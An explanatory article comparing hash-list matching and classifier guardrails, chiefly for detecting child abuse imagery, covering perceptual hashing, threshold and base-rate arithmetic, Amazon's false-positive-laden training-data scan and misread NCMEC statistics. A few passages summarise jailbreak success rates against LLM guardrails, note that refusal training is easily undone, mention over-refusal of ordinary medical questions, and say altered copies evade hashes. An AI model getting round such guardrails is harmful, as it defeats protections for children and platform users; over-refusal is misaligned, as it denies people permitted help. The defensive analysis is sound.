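# Registry-based and judgment-based guardrails for AI systems: abuse imagery, copyright and dangerous biology compared

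## What registry-based and judgment-based guardrails are

A guardrail is an automatic check on what goes into or comes out of a computer system. Online platforms run guardrails on uploaded images, AI companies run them on chatbot questions and answers, and DNA manufacturers run them on customers' orders. Most follow one of two designs. A registry-based guardrail flags content that matches an entry on a curated list of forbidden items, such as photographs that analysts have already confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A judgment-based guardrail uses a trained model to classify content as harmful or not, rather than matching it against a list. Chatbots usually handle questions about weapons this way.

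The division is older than chatbots. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described two strategies for spotting intruders on a computer network: signature detection, which looks for behaviour specified in advance as undesirable, and anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. Twenty years later, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach's *Algorithmic content moderation* made a similar distinction between the tools used by Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Matching tools test whether two files show the same image, while classification tools sort a file with no earlier version on record into a category such as spam or hate speech. Lists also have many everyday uses. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) gives the standard examples of blocked phone numbers, known phishing links,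 and fingerprints of malware and harmful media.

### The two decision rules

Both designs reduce to a number and a cut-off. A registry-based guardrail usually starts by computing a fingerprint, a short code derived from an image, text or recording so that a system can recognise copies. It then measures the distance between the new item's fingerprint and every fingerprint on the list, and keeps the smallest. Writing x for the new item, L for the list and t for the match threshold, the rule is:

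flag x if the distance from x to the nearest item in L is at most t

When t is zero, only exact copies match. That is too strict for pictures, because changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that change little when somebody resizes or recompresses an image, and set t somewhat above zero. DNA manufacturers can use the same kind of rule to compare DNA sequences directly.

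A judgment-based guardrail replaces the distance with a harm score s that a model computes from the content x and its context c, for example the earlier turns of a conversation:

flag x if s(x, c) is at least the threshold

A registry check ignores context. It gives the same answer for the same file, whoever posts it and why. *Common Automation Models*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives the example of a video that a human rights group posts to document war crimes and a terrorist organisation posts as propaganda. Both copies have the same fingerprint. This problem hardly arises for known CSAM because, according to the primer, there is "effectively no context" that would allow it on a service. That is the main reason lists suit it so well.

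The line between the two designs is not always clear. Gorwa and colleagues mention photographs taken milliseconds apart. These are different images, but a matching system should probably treat them as the same, and at that point matching and classification differ only by degree. Lists of banned words are registries by the rule above, but a word that is abusive in one sentence may be harmless in the next. A match with a banned word is therefore much weaker evidence that the content is prohibited than a match with a banned photograph.

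*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety measures), classifies designs more finely, along six dimensions: the stage at which the check runs, the technique, how much text it examines at once, whether it alters the input, whether it needs access to the model's internals, and whether it gives reasons. Among the techniques, rule-based designs apply keywords and other fixed patterns, model-based designs use a classifier or a statistical measure, and others put the question to a large language model (LLM). The last two are judgment-based in the sense used here. The rule-based category is wider than registry-based, because a pattern that recognises the format of a phone number will match numbers that nobody put on a list. The survey reports that rules take little computing power, are easy to inspect, and fail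 on material that departs from the known patterns, all of which is also true of registries. Model-based designs generalise better to new attacks but need training data and more computing power.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest place for a guardrail is the training data. Developers can use keyword filters or classifiers to remove documents, such as those on weapons, before a model learns from them. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, this approach is limited because much of the knowledge is also needed for medicine or computer security, and because a model may piece together a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents.

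Once a model is in use, a check can screen the user's input before it reaches the model. Blocking a request at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer. A check on the output can catch harmful results from innocent-looking requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of an image generator that returns an inappropriate picture in response to a benign prompt. Output checks are slower because they have to wait for the model. Wang and colleagues found that the same detector always added more delay when it checked answers than when it checked prompts. Some designs examine the model's internal activity during generation, which requires access that outsiders to a commercial model do not have.

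The last place for a check is outside the AI system. Someone who obtains a design for a dangerous virus still needs physical material to make it. A DNA manufacturer can compare their order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This check works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

### Three forms of judgment

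Developers build judgment into AI systems in three different ways, and the word "guardrail" often covers all of them.

One is the model's own trained refusal. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for answers that people or other AI systems prefer, until it declines such requests by itself. The rule s(x, c) describes trained refusal only loosely, because there is no separate check with a score to read or a threshold to adjust. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and that further training can undo it quickly. Attempts to fix gaps in refusal can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines requests it should have answered, such as ordinary medical questions.

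A separate classifier is a second model that only sorts content. Its developers label thousands of examples safe or unsafe according to a policy, then train the classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a version whose training examples come from written rules. The variant that needs the least computation is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and generally needs retraining for each new version of that model. Classifiers run fast, but changing the policy means retraining them. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well guardrails follow a supplied policy, notes that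 the risk categories fixed in training largely determine what classifiers can enforce.

The third form is a model that reads the policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the content to be checked, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts on cheating and revise the rule the next day without retraining the model. *CourtGuard* (2026) distinguishes such models from "static guardrails", which have the policy built in. This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. Results also depend on how the policy is written. Artificial Analysis had to write a broad policy itself to compare models of this type, so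 its scores measure the model and the policy together.

A model's own refusals can be mistaken for the effect of a separate guardrail. Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and on average 23.7% of attacks succeeded with no guardrail. An early version of Llama Guard, reading the prompts, let 70.4% of the attacks through, but the target model refused most of those. The attack success rate for the whole system was therefore 22.7%, only one percentage point lower than without the guardrail. These models are old and small, and the levels will not carry over to current systems, but the gap between a guardrail's own miss rate and the system's failure rate is worth looking for in any published figure.

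### Counting the errors

Three measures are common throughout the field. Recall, r, is the share of forbidden items that a check flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of permitted items that it flags. Some sources instead report specificity, which is 1 - f. Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden.

Precision depends on something that is no property of the check at all, the share q of forbidden items in the traffic. Out of all items, a fraction rq are forbidden and flagged, and a fraction f(1 - q) are permitted and flagged. So:

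precision = rq / (rq + f(1 - q))

Suppose a platform handles a million items, of which ten are forbidden, and its check has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag about 9.5 of the forbidden items and about 1,000 of the 999,990 permitted ones. Precision is below 1%, so a reviewer would open more than a hundred permitted items for each forbidden one. Most people expect a far better result from a check that is right on 99.9% of permitted items, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

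Axelsson applied the same formula to a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate had to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be genuine. Cutting recall to 0.7 lowered precision only from 66% to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 lowered it to about 2%, and he thought nobody would still pay attention to the alarm at that level. When forbidden items are very rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate, f, than on recall, r.

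The problem is milder for chatbots. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of what users send, and at that share the check in the example above would have a precision of nearly 99%. Real guardrail models are less accurate. Among the 18 tested in *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard-8B had notably low error rates on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, slightly under half of all flags are correct when q is 8%, but only about one in 10,000 is correct when q is one in 100,000, as on the platform above, so a model that is tolerable as a chatbot filter could be useless for scanning everybody's photographs.

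Both r and f depend on the threshold and the test. A looser match or a lower score requirement catches more harmful material but also wrongly flags more harmless material. One guardrail in Wang and colleagues' survey flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they looked toxic, so that figure doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts.

A registry's recall is the share of forbidden material in circulation that consists of copies of listed items, multiplied by the share of those copies that the matching recognises. If a list covers 60% of the material and the matching recognises 98% of the copies, overall recall is about 59%. Testers can measure the matching rate by altering known files and running the check. The share the list covers is much harder to measure, since nobody has a full count of the unlisted material.

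Judgment-based checks face this difficulty directly. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, an opinion piece on a proposed EU law, Wilde (2026) argues that the error rate for detecting never-before-seen CSAM cannot be established even in principle, because a representative sample of unidentified material is a contradiction in terms. This argument is strong for recall. Testers can hold back recently identified files and see whether a model finds them, but those files may differ from the ones investigators have not found. The argument is weaker for the false positive rate. Nearly everything in ordinary traffic is permitted, so a random sample with human review of the flags would give a usable estimate, and the formula shows that precision depends mostly on this rate.

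### Five questions for any guardrail

Every check has a coverage gap, which is the forbidden content that nothing in its list or training represents. A registry's gap is clear, since it includes every forbidden item that nobody has listed yet. A model's gap is harder to locate in advance, because how far the model generalises has to be found by testing.

A registry can correctly identify a copyrighted clip and still wrongly block it, because a match does not establish a violation. The clip may be part of a news report or a parody that the law permits. A judgment-based check can consider how the clip is used, but it can also misread the context.

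People can try to evade a registry-based guardrail by altering a copy, which becomes harder to match with confidence the further it departs from the original. For guardrails that rely on a model's judgment, *TRACE* found that performance varied considerably with the type of attack. A single average over attacks can therefore hide a serious weakness. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the most effective attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guardrails, about as often as with no guardrail.

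Axelsson noted that a database of signatures needs frequent updates. Adding an entry takes little work once somebody has found and verified the item, but people must keep finding and verifying new ones. A classifier needs new labelled examples and retraining. A policy-reading model may need only an edited paragraph, but it uses more computing power on every item it reads.

Guardrails differ in whether anyone can explain their decisions and whether the person affected can contest them. In principle, a registry gives the clearest explanation, which is the entry that matched. But the lists are usually secret, and Gorwa and colleagues complained that even vetted researchers and trusted auditors could not inspect them. A classifier gives a score without a reason. Policy-reading models do give written reasoning, which a user can dispute, but researchers are still working on how to tell whether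 that reasoning matches what actually produced the answer.

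## Matching images against lists of known child abuse material

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a list of known CSAM. NCMEC is a nonprofit that Congress established to collect tips about child sexual exploitation and pass them to the police. It shares the list with technology companies as hashes, or digital fingerprints, so they can check files against it without holding the images themselves.

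### From a verified image to a report

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC lists a hash only after its analysts have confirmed in at least three reviews that the file is CSAM. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A company that uses the list computes the hash of each new file and checks whether the list contains a hash within the match threshold.

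Companies handle matches differently. Amazon has human reviewers verify matches in Amazon Photos, its consumer photo storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025. Other systems report matches automatically. Using NCMEC's list is voluntary, but US companies must by law report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police.

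To set this up, a company needs both a program that computes and compares hashes and a list to compare them with. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, written for software developers, notes that not every supplier offers both. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that assesses reports of CSAM, supplies another list.

NCMEC also uses matching to reduce its own workload. Once staff have labelled a file, NCMEC's systems recognise it in later reports, so nobody has to look at it again. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

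### Exact and approximate matching

The simplest kind of matching uses cryptographic hashes, such as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256. These match only identical files, so they need no similarity threshold.

Matching MD5 or SHA-1 hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical, but not proof. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of published data on child exploitation reports, objects to NCMEC's statement to Congress that images with the same MD5 hash are identical. People can deliberately construct different files that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash, but two different ordinary files are so unlikely to share one by chance that a scanning system can ignore the possibility.

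Many services convert or compress pictures when users share them, and cryptographic hashes miss the resulting copies. Perceptual hashes can still match most of them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gives a simplified example in *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). A program converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for the others, which gives a hash of 25 digits. Saving the picture in another format changes the file's data but hardly affects which squares are brighter than average, so the hash stays almost the same.

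Perceptual hashing compares how pictures look overall and does not recognise what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might.

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed the best-known perceptual hash for CSAM, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It also divides an image into squares, but it measures edge strength in each square instead of brightness. NCMEC uses PhotoDNA alongside MD5 and SHA-1. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) call it the de facto standard for this purpose in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, but Microsoft restricts access to the software, so they had to leave it out of their test on a million images. Much of the open evidence on error rates comes from other hashes.

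PDQ is a hashing program that Facebook, now Meta, uses to detect harmful images. The company released the code publicly in August 2019 with *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*. PDQ converts an image to greyscale, smooths it and reduces it to 64 by 64 points. It then describes the result as a combination of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps a 16 by 16 block of values for the broad ones. Each value becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 otherwise, which produces a 256-bit hash. The program also gives each image a quality score, because pictures with few features, such as plain backgrounds, are more likely to match by accident.

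### Counting the differing bits

To compare two PDQ hashes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. This count is the Hamming distance. Here is a toy example with hashes of 16 bits:

- Listed image: 0110 1001 1100 0101
- New image A: 0110 1011 1100 0101
- New image B: 1100 0011 0101 0110

Image A differs from the listed image only at the seventh bit, so its distance is 1. Image B differs at two bits in every group of four, so its distance is 8.

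PDQ's documentation, as quoted on the software package directory pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two hashes as a match when their distance is 31 or less, which is about 12% of the 256 bits. The same proportion of 16 bits would be slightly under two, so image A would match and image B would not. B's distance is typical of unrelated pictures. Each bit has about an even chance of differing between two such pictures, so on average half the bits differ, or 128 for PDQ.

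McKeown and Buchanan checked this by comparing each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. The recommended threshold is almost 12 standard deviations below that average, so a false match would practically never occur if distances followed a bell curve. Yet the closest pair in the sample differed by only 10 bits. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates beforehand, so the pair may have been two versions of one photograph. It could also have been two different pictures that looked alike, which would be more worrying for a scanning system.

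Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) found the same kind of problem in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, when they tested fingerprints for tracing where media files came from. Their largest image set came from a product catalogue, and most of the false matches were between near-copies within it. The number of false matches therefore depends heavily on how many lookalikes the scanned material contains, so a test on holiday photographs may not predict the result for another collection.

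### How many copies a perceptual hash recognises

In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), two of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten police investigations. Officers had already reviewed the images and classified them as child exploitation material. When the researchers converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% of the copies had hashes within a distance of 30 from the original's, and nearly 95% had the same hash. PDQ took longer to compute than MD5, but most images needed less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

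McKeown and Buchanan had similar results for heavy compression, which changed the PDQ hash by an average of 2.4 bits. Small preview images differed from their originals by about 18 bits on average, still within the threshold.

Larger alterations gave much worse results. In the Australian tests, PDQ missed just over half of the copies after one alteration, which the researchers called an extreme example. The worst alteration in McKeown and Buchanan's study produced an average distance of 127 bits, about the same as for two unrelated pictures. These results are for the hash alone, and a service that also runs other checks may do better.

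It is less clear how often people exploit these weaknesses. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes current perceptual hash systems as widely vulnerable to deliberate attack, but reports no known real-world attack in over a decade of use. Ofcom also found little evidence that year on whether the attacks researchers had demonstrated would work at scale. Undetected attacks would leave little evidence, so the lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring.

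### Choosing the threshold

How loose a threshold can safely be depends on the size of the list, because every entry adds another chance of a false match. Let p be the chance that a permitted image falls within the threshold of any one entry, and N the number of entries. The expected number of false matches for each permitted image is then:

expected false matches = N × p

Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that services with millions of entries keep p at one in ten million or lower. One in ten million would be far too high for a list as long as NCMEC's, because across 12.1 million entries it gives 1.2 false matches for every permitted image. To flag only one permitted image in a million, p would have to be about 8 in 100 trillion. This calculation is rough because NCMEC's list includes videos and because lookalikes are not evenly spread across the entries, but it shows why a threshold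 that works well on a small list can fail on a large one.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* reports that large services have set their near-matching for very high precision, because fewer false matches mean less work for human reviewers and fewer intrusions on the privacy of innocent users.

### Amazon's scan of AI training data

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items, including images and videos from the web, before using them to train its AI models. It compared each item with a database of known CSAM and flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed all of these from the training data and reported them to NCMEC.

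An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026, reprinted in The Star). Nobody outside the company knew the percentage until Amazon (2026) wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley on 22 April 2026 that human reviewers had since checked the flagged items. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 99.60% were false positives. Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports.

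The precision of the scan was therefore:

precision = 4,376 / (4,376 + 1,093,671) = 0.4%

Only about one flag in 250 was correct. The false positive rate, however, was low. Amazon has not published the exact number of items it scanned, but "billions" means at least two billion, which puts the false positive rate at no more than about 0.055%. In other words, the scan correctly passed over 99.94% of permitted items. In the formula from the previous section, rq is the share of all scanned items that were both forbidden and flagged. With two billion items, that share was about 2.2 in a million:

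precision = 0.0000022 / (0.0000022 + 0.00055) = 0.4%

If Amazon scanned more than two billion items, both rates were lower, but the precision was the same. The base rate of known CSAM was so low that a small error rate on everything else produced 250 times as many false flags as true ones.

The figures are much weaker evidence of how hash matching would perform at a stricter threshold. Suppose a stricter setting had removed 99.9% of the false positives and lost a tenth of the true matches. It would have flagged about 3,940 forbidden items and 1,090 permitted ones, a precision of 78%. Whether any real setting would have done this depends on how far the true and false matches were from the listed images. Amazon has not published those distances, the threshold it used or the name of the hash. It said that it did not use the tools of Thorn, a nonprofit whose software checks uploads to Amazon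 Photos.

Recall is unknown too. The reviewers looked at items the scan had flagged, so their count does not measure how many copies of known images it missed. Amazon wrote that it had added filters that "substantially reduce the false positive rate", but gave no new rate.

The case does limit what anyone can claim for matching in general. In June 2026 the IWF's chief technology officer, Sexton (2026), wrote in *Separating fact from fiction* that hash matching checks whether a number is in a database and that, if it is, "we know the content is an image of a child being ...". That is true of an exact match with a correctly verified entry, but not of every near match, because the meaning of a near match depends on the threshold.

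A loose threshold may have been reasonable for cleaning the training data, because wrongly deleting a million items out of billions does an AI developer very little harm, and keeping real CSAM would be much worse. The mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting, without human review. Each report took some attention from an organisation that looks for children in danger. In a service with user accounts, a false report would also put an innocent person under suspicion. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* notes that many people depend on a few accounts for many services, so a false flag can be devastating.

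### How the reports were misread

For about six months, many people believed that Amazon's reports were about images made by AI. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The Times ran the story under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet.

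The confusion came from a checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form that lets a company mark a report "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defines the mark as meaning that a file is believed to be AI-generated. Companies also ticked the box when a user had asked a chatbot for CSAM in words, when a user had uploaded a known image with a prompt, or, in Amazon's case, when the company had found a suspected match while preparing data to train an AI model.

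The newspaper soon published a correction. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the correction said that the total included attempts to create such material as well as the material itself. This was still wrong about most of the reports. Amazon gave the actual explanation in Bloomberg's story of 29 January 2026, saying that none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

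On the same day, Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies use the checkbox, wrote to NCMEC. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn also mentioned a Senate bill's press release that had cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate, and asked NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options.

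The letter described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM. In an update the next day, Pfefferkorn acknowledged Amazon's remark about false positives and wrote that many of the reports seemed not to involve CSAM. Amazon's later count showed that nearly all its reports for the year did not involve CSAM. The public had therefore wrongly believed first that the reports involved AI-generated images, and then that they involved real ones.

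NCMEC could not have corrected either error by looking at the files. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash, and that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. NCMEC was already planning a more detailed form, but it pointed out that companies decide how much information to provide.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of its AI-related reports, *Generative AI (GAI)*, which puts the total for 2025 at 1.5 million. That total still includes the reports that Amazon later retracted.

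| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
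| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |

Amazon's scans account for nearly three-quarters of the total. About 182,000 reports, or 12%, concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. The headlines had greatly exaggerated this part of the problem, but Pfefferkorn's conclusion that AI-generated CSAM reports were "very low-volume" understated it. Even without Amazon, the categories add up to at least 330,000 reports, about five times the total for 2024.

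Companies ticked the checkbox for many files that had nothing to do with AI generation, and they also left it blank for most AI-generated files. From January 2023 to December 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that reported them had marked only about 11,000 files as such. The NCMEC staff's count is therefore the better measure of how much AI-generated CSAM companies are reporting, though it should be treated as a minimum because staff may not recognise every generated image.

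### What a list catches and what it misses

A list is very good at stopping the same image from coming back. Analysts decide once whether an image is CSAM, and every company that uses the list can act on that decision. When a new file closely matches a listed image, a reviewer can usually tell quickly by looking whether it is a copy, and seldom has to reconsider the person's age or the picture's purpose. The repetition in NCMEC's figures shows that much of the material in circulation is old, so stopping known images is a large part of the task.

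These benefits depend on the entries being correct. Outsiders can hardly check them, because possessing the original images is usually illegal, and Ofcom notes that it may be impossible to find out why a particular hash is on a list. A wrong entry would produce the same false match at every company that used it, so every list needs ongoing correction, and NCMEC's repeated reviews are important. Changing to a better kind of hash is also difficult, because the new hashes have to be computed from the original images. An organisation that has kept only the old hashes would have to rebuild its list from scratch.

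The lists do not cover new images, which have no entry until somebody finds and verifies them. This applies even to a different photograph of a known victim, because a perceptual hash compares pictures and cannot recognise people. Loosening the match threshold does not help much, because the extra matches are mostly harmless pictures, as Amazon's scan showed.

The gap is a particular problem because the newest images may show a child who is still being abused. Partly to address this, NCMEC automatically matches files against its list and sets aside those that analysts have already seen, so that they can spend their time on newer ones. This helps people find new victims, but only after a person or another system has brought the new image to NCMEC's attention.

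Verified AI-generated images can be listed like photographs, and OpenAI's guide for developers mentions that NCMEC now offers a list of them. An entry stops only further copies of that image, not new images made with the same software.

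## Detecting child abuse imagery that is on no list

Companies can match an image against a list of known CSAM only after somebody has found and verified it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. Some new images are photographs, and others come from AI image generators, which can produce any number of pictures that are on no list. To catch both kinds when they first appear, companies use classifiers that judge what a picture shows.

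### What the 2025 counts measure

The most widely quoted figures on AI-generated CSAM are in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. These files came from 491 reports, because one report can lead to many files. The analysts classed another 82 items as non-photographic, such as cartoons and drawings, which fall under a different British law.

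Of the 8,029 files the IWF counted in 2025, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, which led to headlines about a 260-fold increase. The number of still images fell by about a third, which got less attention. The IWF counted 15,036 files over the two years, so about 7,000 were from 2024, nearly all of them stills, compared with 4,586 stills in 2025. Its analysts suspect that people making this material switched to video as open-source video models became widely available.

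None of these figures estimates how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The IWF notes that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In 2023, for example, analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images in a month on a single forum and judged 11,108 worth assessing as potentially criminal, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. In Gioino (2026), *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, Stroebel, head of research at Thorn, the nonprofit whose software checks uploads to Amazon Photos, called such numbers "the tip of the iceberg". She said they include only what somebody has detected or reported. Analysts may also mistake generated images for photographs. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only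 because they already know the victim it depicts.

Even so, AI-generated images made up only about 1% of the 449,298 images that IWF analysts recorded as child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The IWF adds realistic ones to the same hash list as photographs. Even if all 8,029 AI-generated files were new entries, they made up at most 2.5% of the year's additions, so most of the imagery that had been missing from the list was not AI-generated. The proportion may be changing quickly, since the IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

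### How classifiers rank unseen images

A check that relies only on a list misses new images. At the UK border, officers can scan a traveller's phone in about 15 seconds for files in the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds known CSAM from British police investigations. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the scan will not detect newly made images that are not yet in the database.

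A classifier can flag abuse imagery that is on no list because it does not need an earlier copy to compare against. An organisation with lawful access to verified CSAM trains the classifier on that material and on lawful pictures. The classifier then scores each new picture for how likely it is to be CSAM. The lawful examples are as important as the illegal ones, because a model that had learned to recognise only nudity would also flag adult pornography and family photographs.

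Thorn trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to Thorn's *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection*, the classifier sorts files into CSAM, pornography and benign content. Each customer chooses a precision level, which works like the score threshold described in the first section.

Google's Content Safety API, a classifier offered to certain partners, uses the score to set the order of review. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that a higher priority means the file is more likely to contain CSAM. Suppose a service has 1,000 suspicious files and its reviewers can look at 200 today. A good ranking will put most of the illegal files among those 200. Otherwise, they may wait in the queue for days even though the classifier has flagged them.

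It is hard to tell how much classifiers add to matching in practice, because platforms do not usually disclose which tool found which file. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* cites Google's estimate that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is already known. Classifiers could therefore have added at most the other 10%, and some of that may have come from users' complaints. Known images are also easier to find, so they probably make up a larger share of Google's reports than of the imagery in circulation.

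Thorn's software matched just under two million known files in 2024 and flagged more than 2.2 million as potentially new, according to Thorn's *Today the internet is safer*. The number flagged as potentially new rose to more than 3.84 million in 2025, according to Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* (2026). These figures differ from Google's estimate but do not contradict it, because Thorn counts files that its classifier flagged for further review, while Google's estimate covers files it went on to report. Thorn's totals could include many false positives.

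### What is known about error rates

Companies have published very little about the accuracy of these classifiers. An early press report on Thorn's software was headlined *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’*. Readers cannot interpret that figure without knowing the test set.

With 99% precision, there are 99 correct flags for every wrong one. If half the pictures in the test were CSAM, the recall r must have been 99 times the false positive rate f. Now suppose a company runs the same classifier on a service where a share q of the pictures is CSAM. The formula from the first section becomes:

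precision = 99q / (99q + 1 - q)

When q is one in 100,000, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct, a precision of 0.1%. To reach 99% precision on that service, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about one in ten million. That precision is therefore much harder to achieve on ordinary uploads than on a balanced test set.

In 2024 Thorn and Hive, a company that sells content moderation software, began jointly offering a classifier. Hive's chief executive, Guo, told Ars Technica that extensive testing had substantially reduced both false positives and false negatives. Guo would not share the statistics, but argued that platforms would not want a tool that was wrong 99 times out of 100 (*Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse*, 2024). That is reasonable, but it rules out only a precision of 1% or less. Neither OpenAI's guide nor NCMEC's policy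 paper gives a recall or false positive rate for Google's classifier.

Ofcom appears satisfied with the technology. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that when Ofcom completed new online safety rules in November 2026, it dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it trusted only tools that look for CSAM images highly enough. Ofcom may have seen evidence that companies keep private. Its confidence is some evidence that the tools work, but outsiders can't use it to work out how many innocent users a given classifier would flag.

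### Why outsiders can hardly test a classifier

For most kinds of guardrail, an independent researcher can collect forbidden examples, run the check and publish the results and the test set. *TRACE*, for example, compared 18 guardrail models in this way. With CSAM, the test set is illegal. UK law has an *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, but anyone who makes such an image must prove that it was necessary for a purpose such as preventing or investigating crime, or for the work of the security services. A university laboratory would take a serious legal risk by comparing commercial classifiers.

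As a result, few organisations can train a classifier, and those that can are often the only ones able to test it. They cannot release their test images, so outsiders cannot find out whether those images resemble the training data too closely, which can happen even when the developer is honest. A recall figure from two years ago may also no longer hold, because AI-generated images have changed. The IWF's analysts used to notice an overly polished look in many of them, but by 2025 many looked as grainy and imperfect as ordinary photographs.

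The restriction limits tests of recall much more than tests of false positives. Anyone with access to a classifier could run it on lawful pictures and count how many it flags, without handling any CSAM. Vendors could allow such tests now, and the most useful would include the lawful pictures a classifier is most likely to flag wrongly, such as family photographs taken on a beach.

Measuring recall requires help from an authority that already holds verified material. It could run several vendors' classifiers on its own premises, using images found after the vendors had finished training, and publish only the results. Dalins and colleagues did something similar when they tested PDQ, a perceptual hashing algorithm, on Australian police files, so this kind of testing is possible.

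### Safeguards in image generators

Developers of image generators can also try to prevent these images from being made. Thorn (2025) recommends that they first remove harmful content from the training data, report any CSAM they find, and keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material. It also recommends biasing the model against generating sexual content involving children and testing it for prompts that still produce such content.

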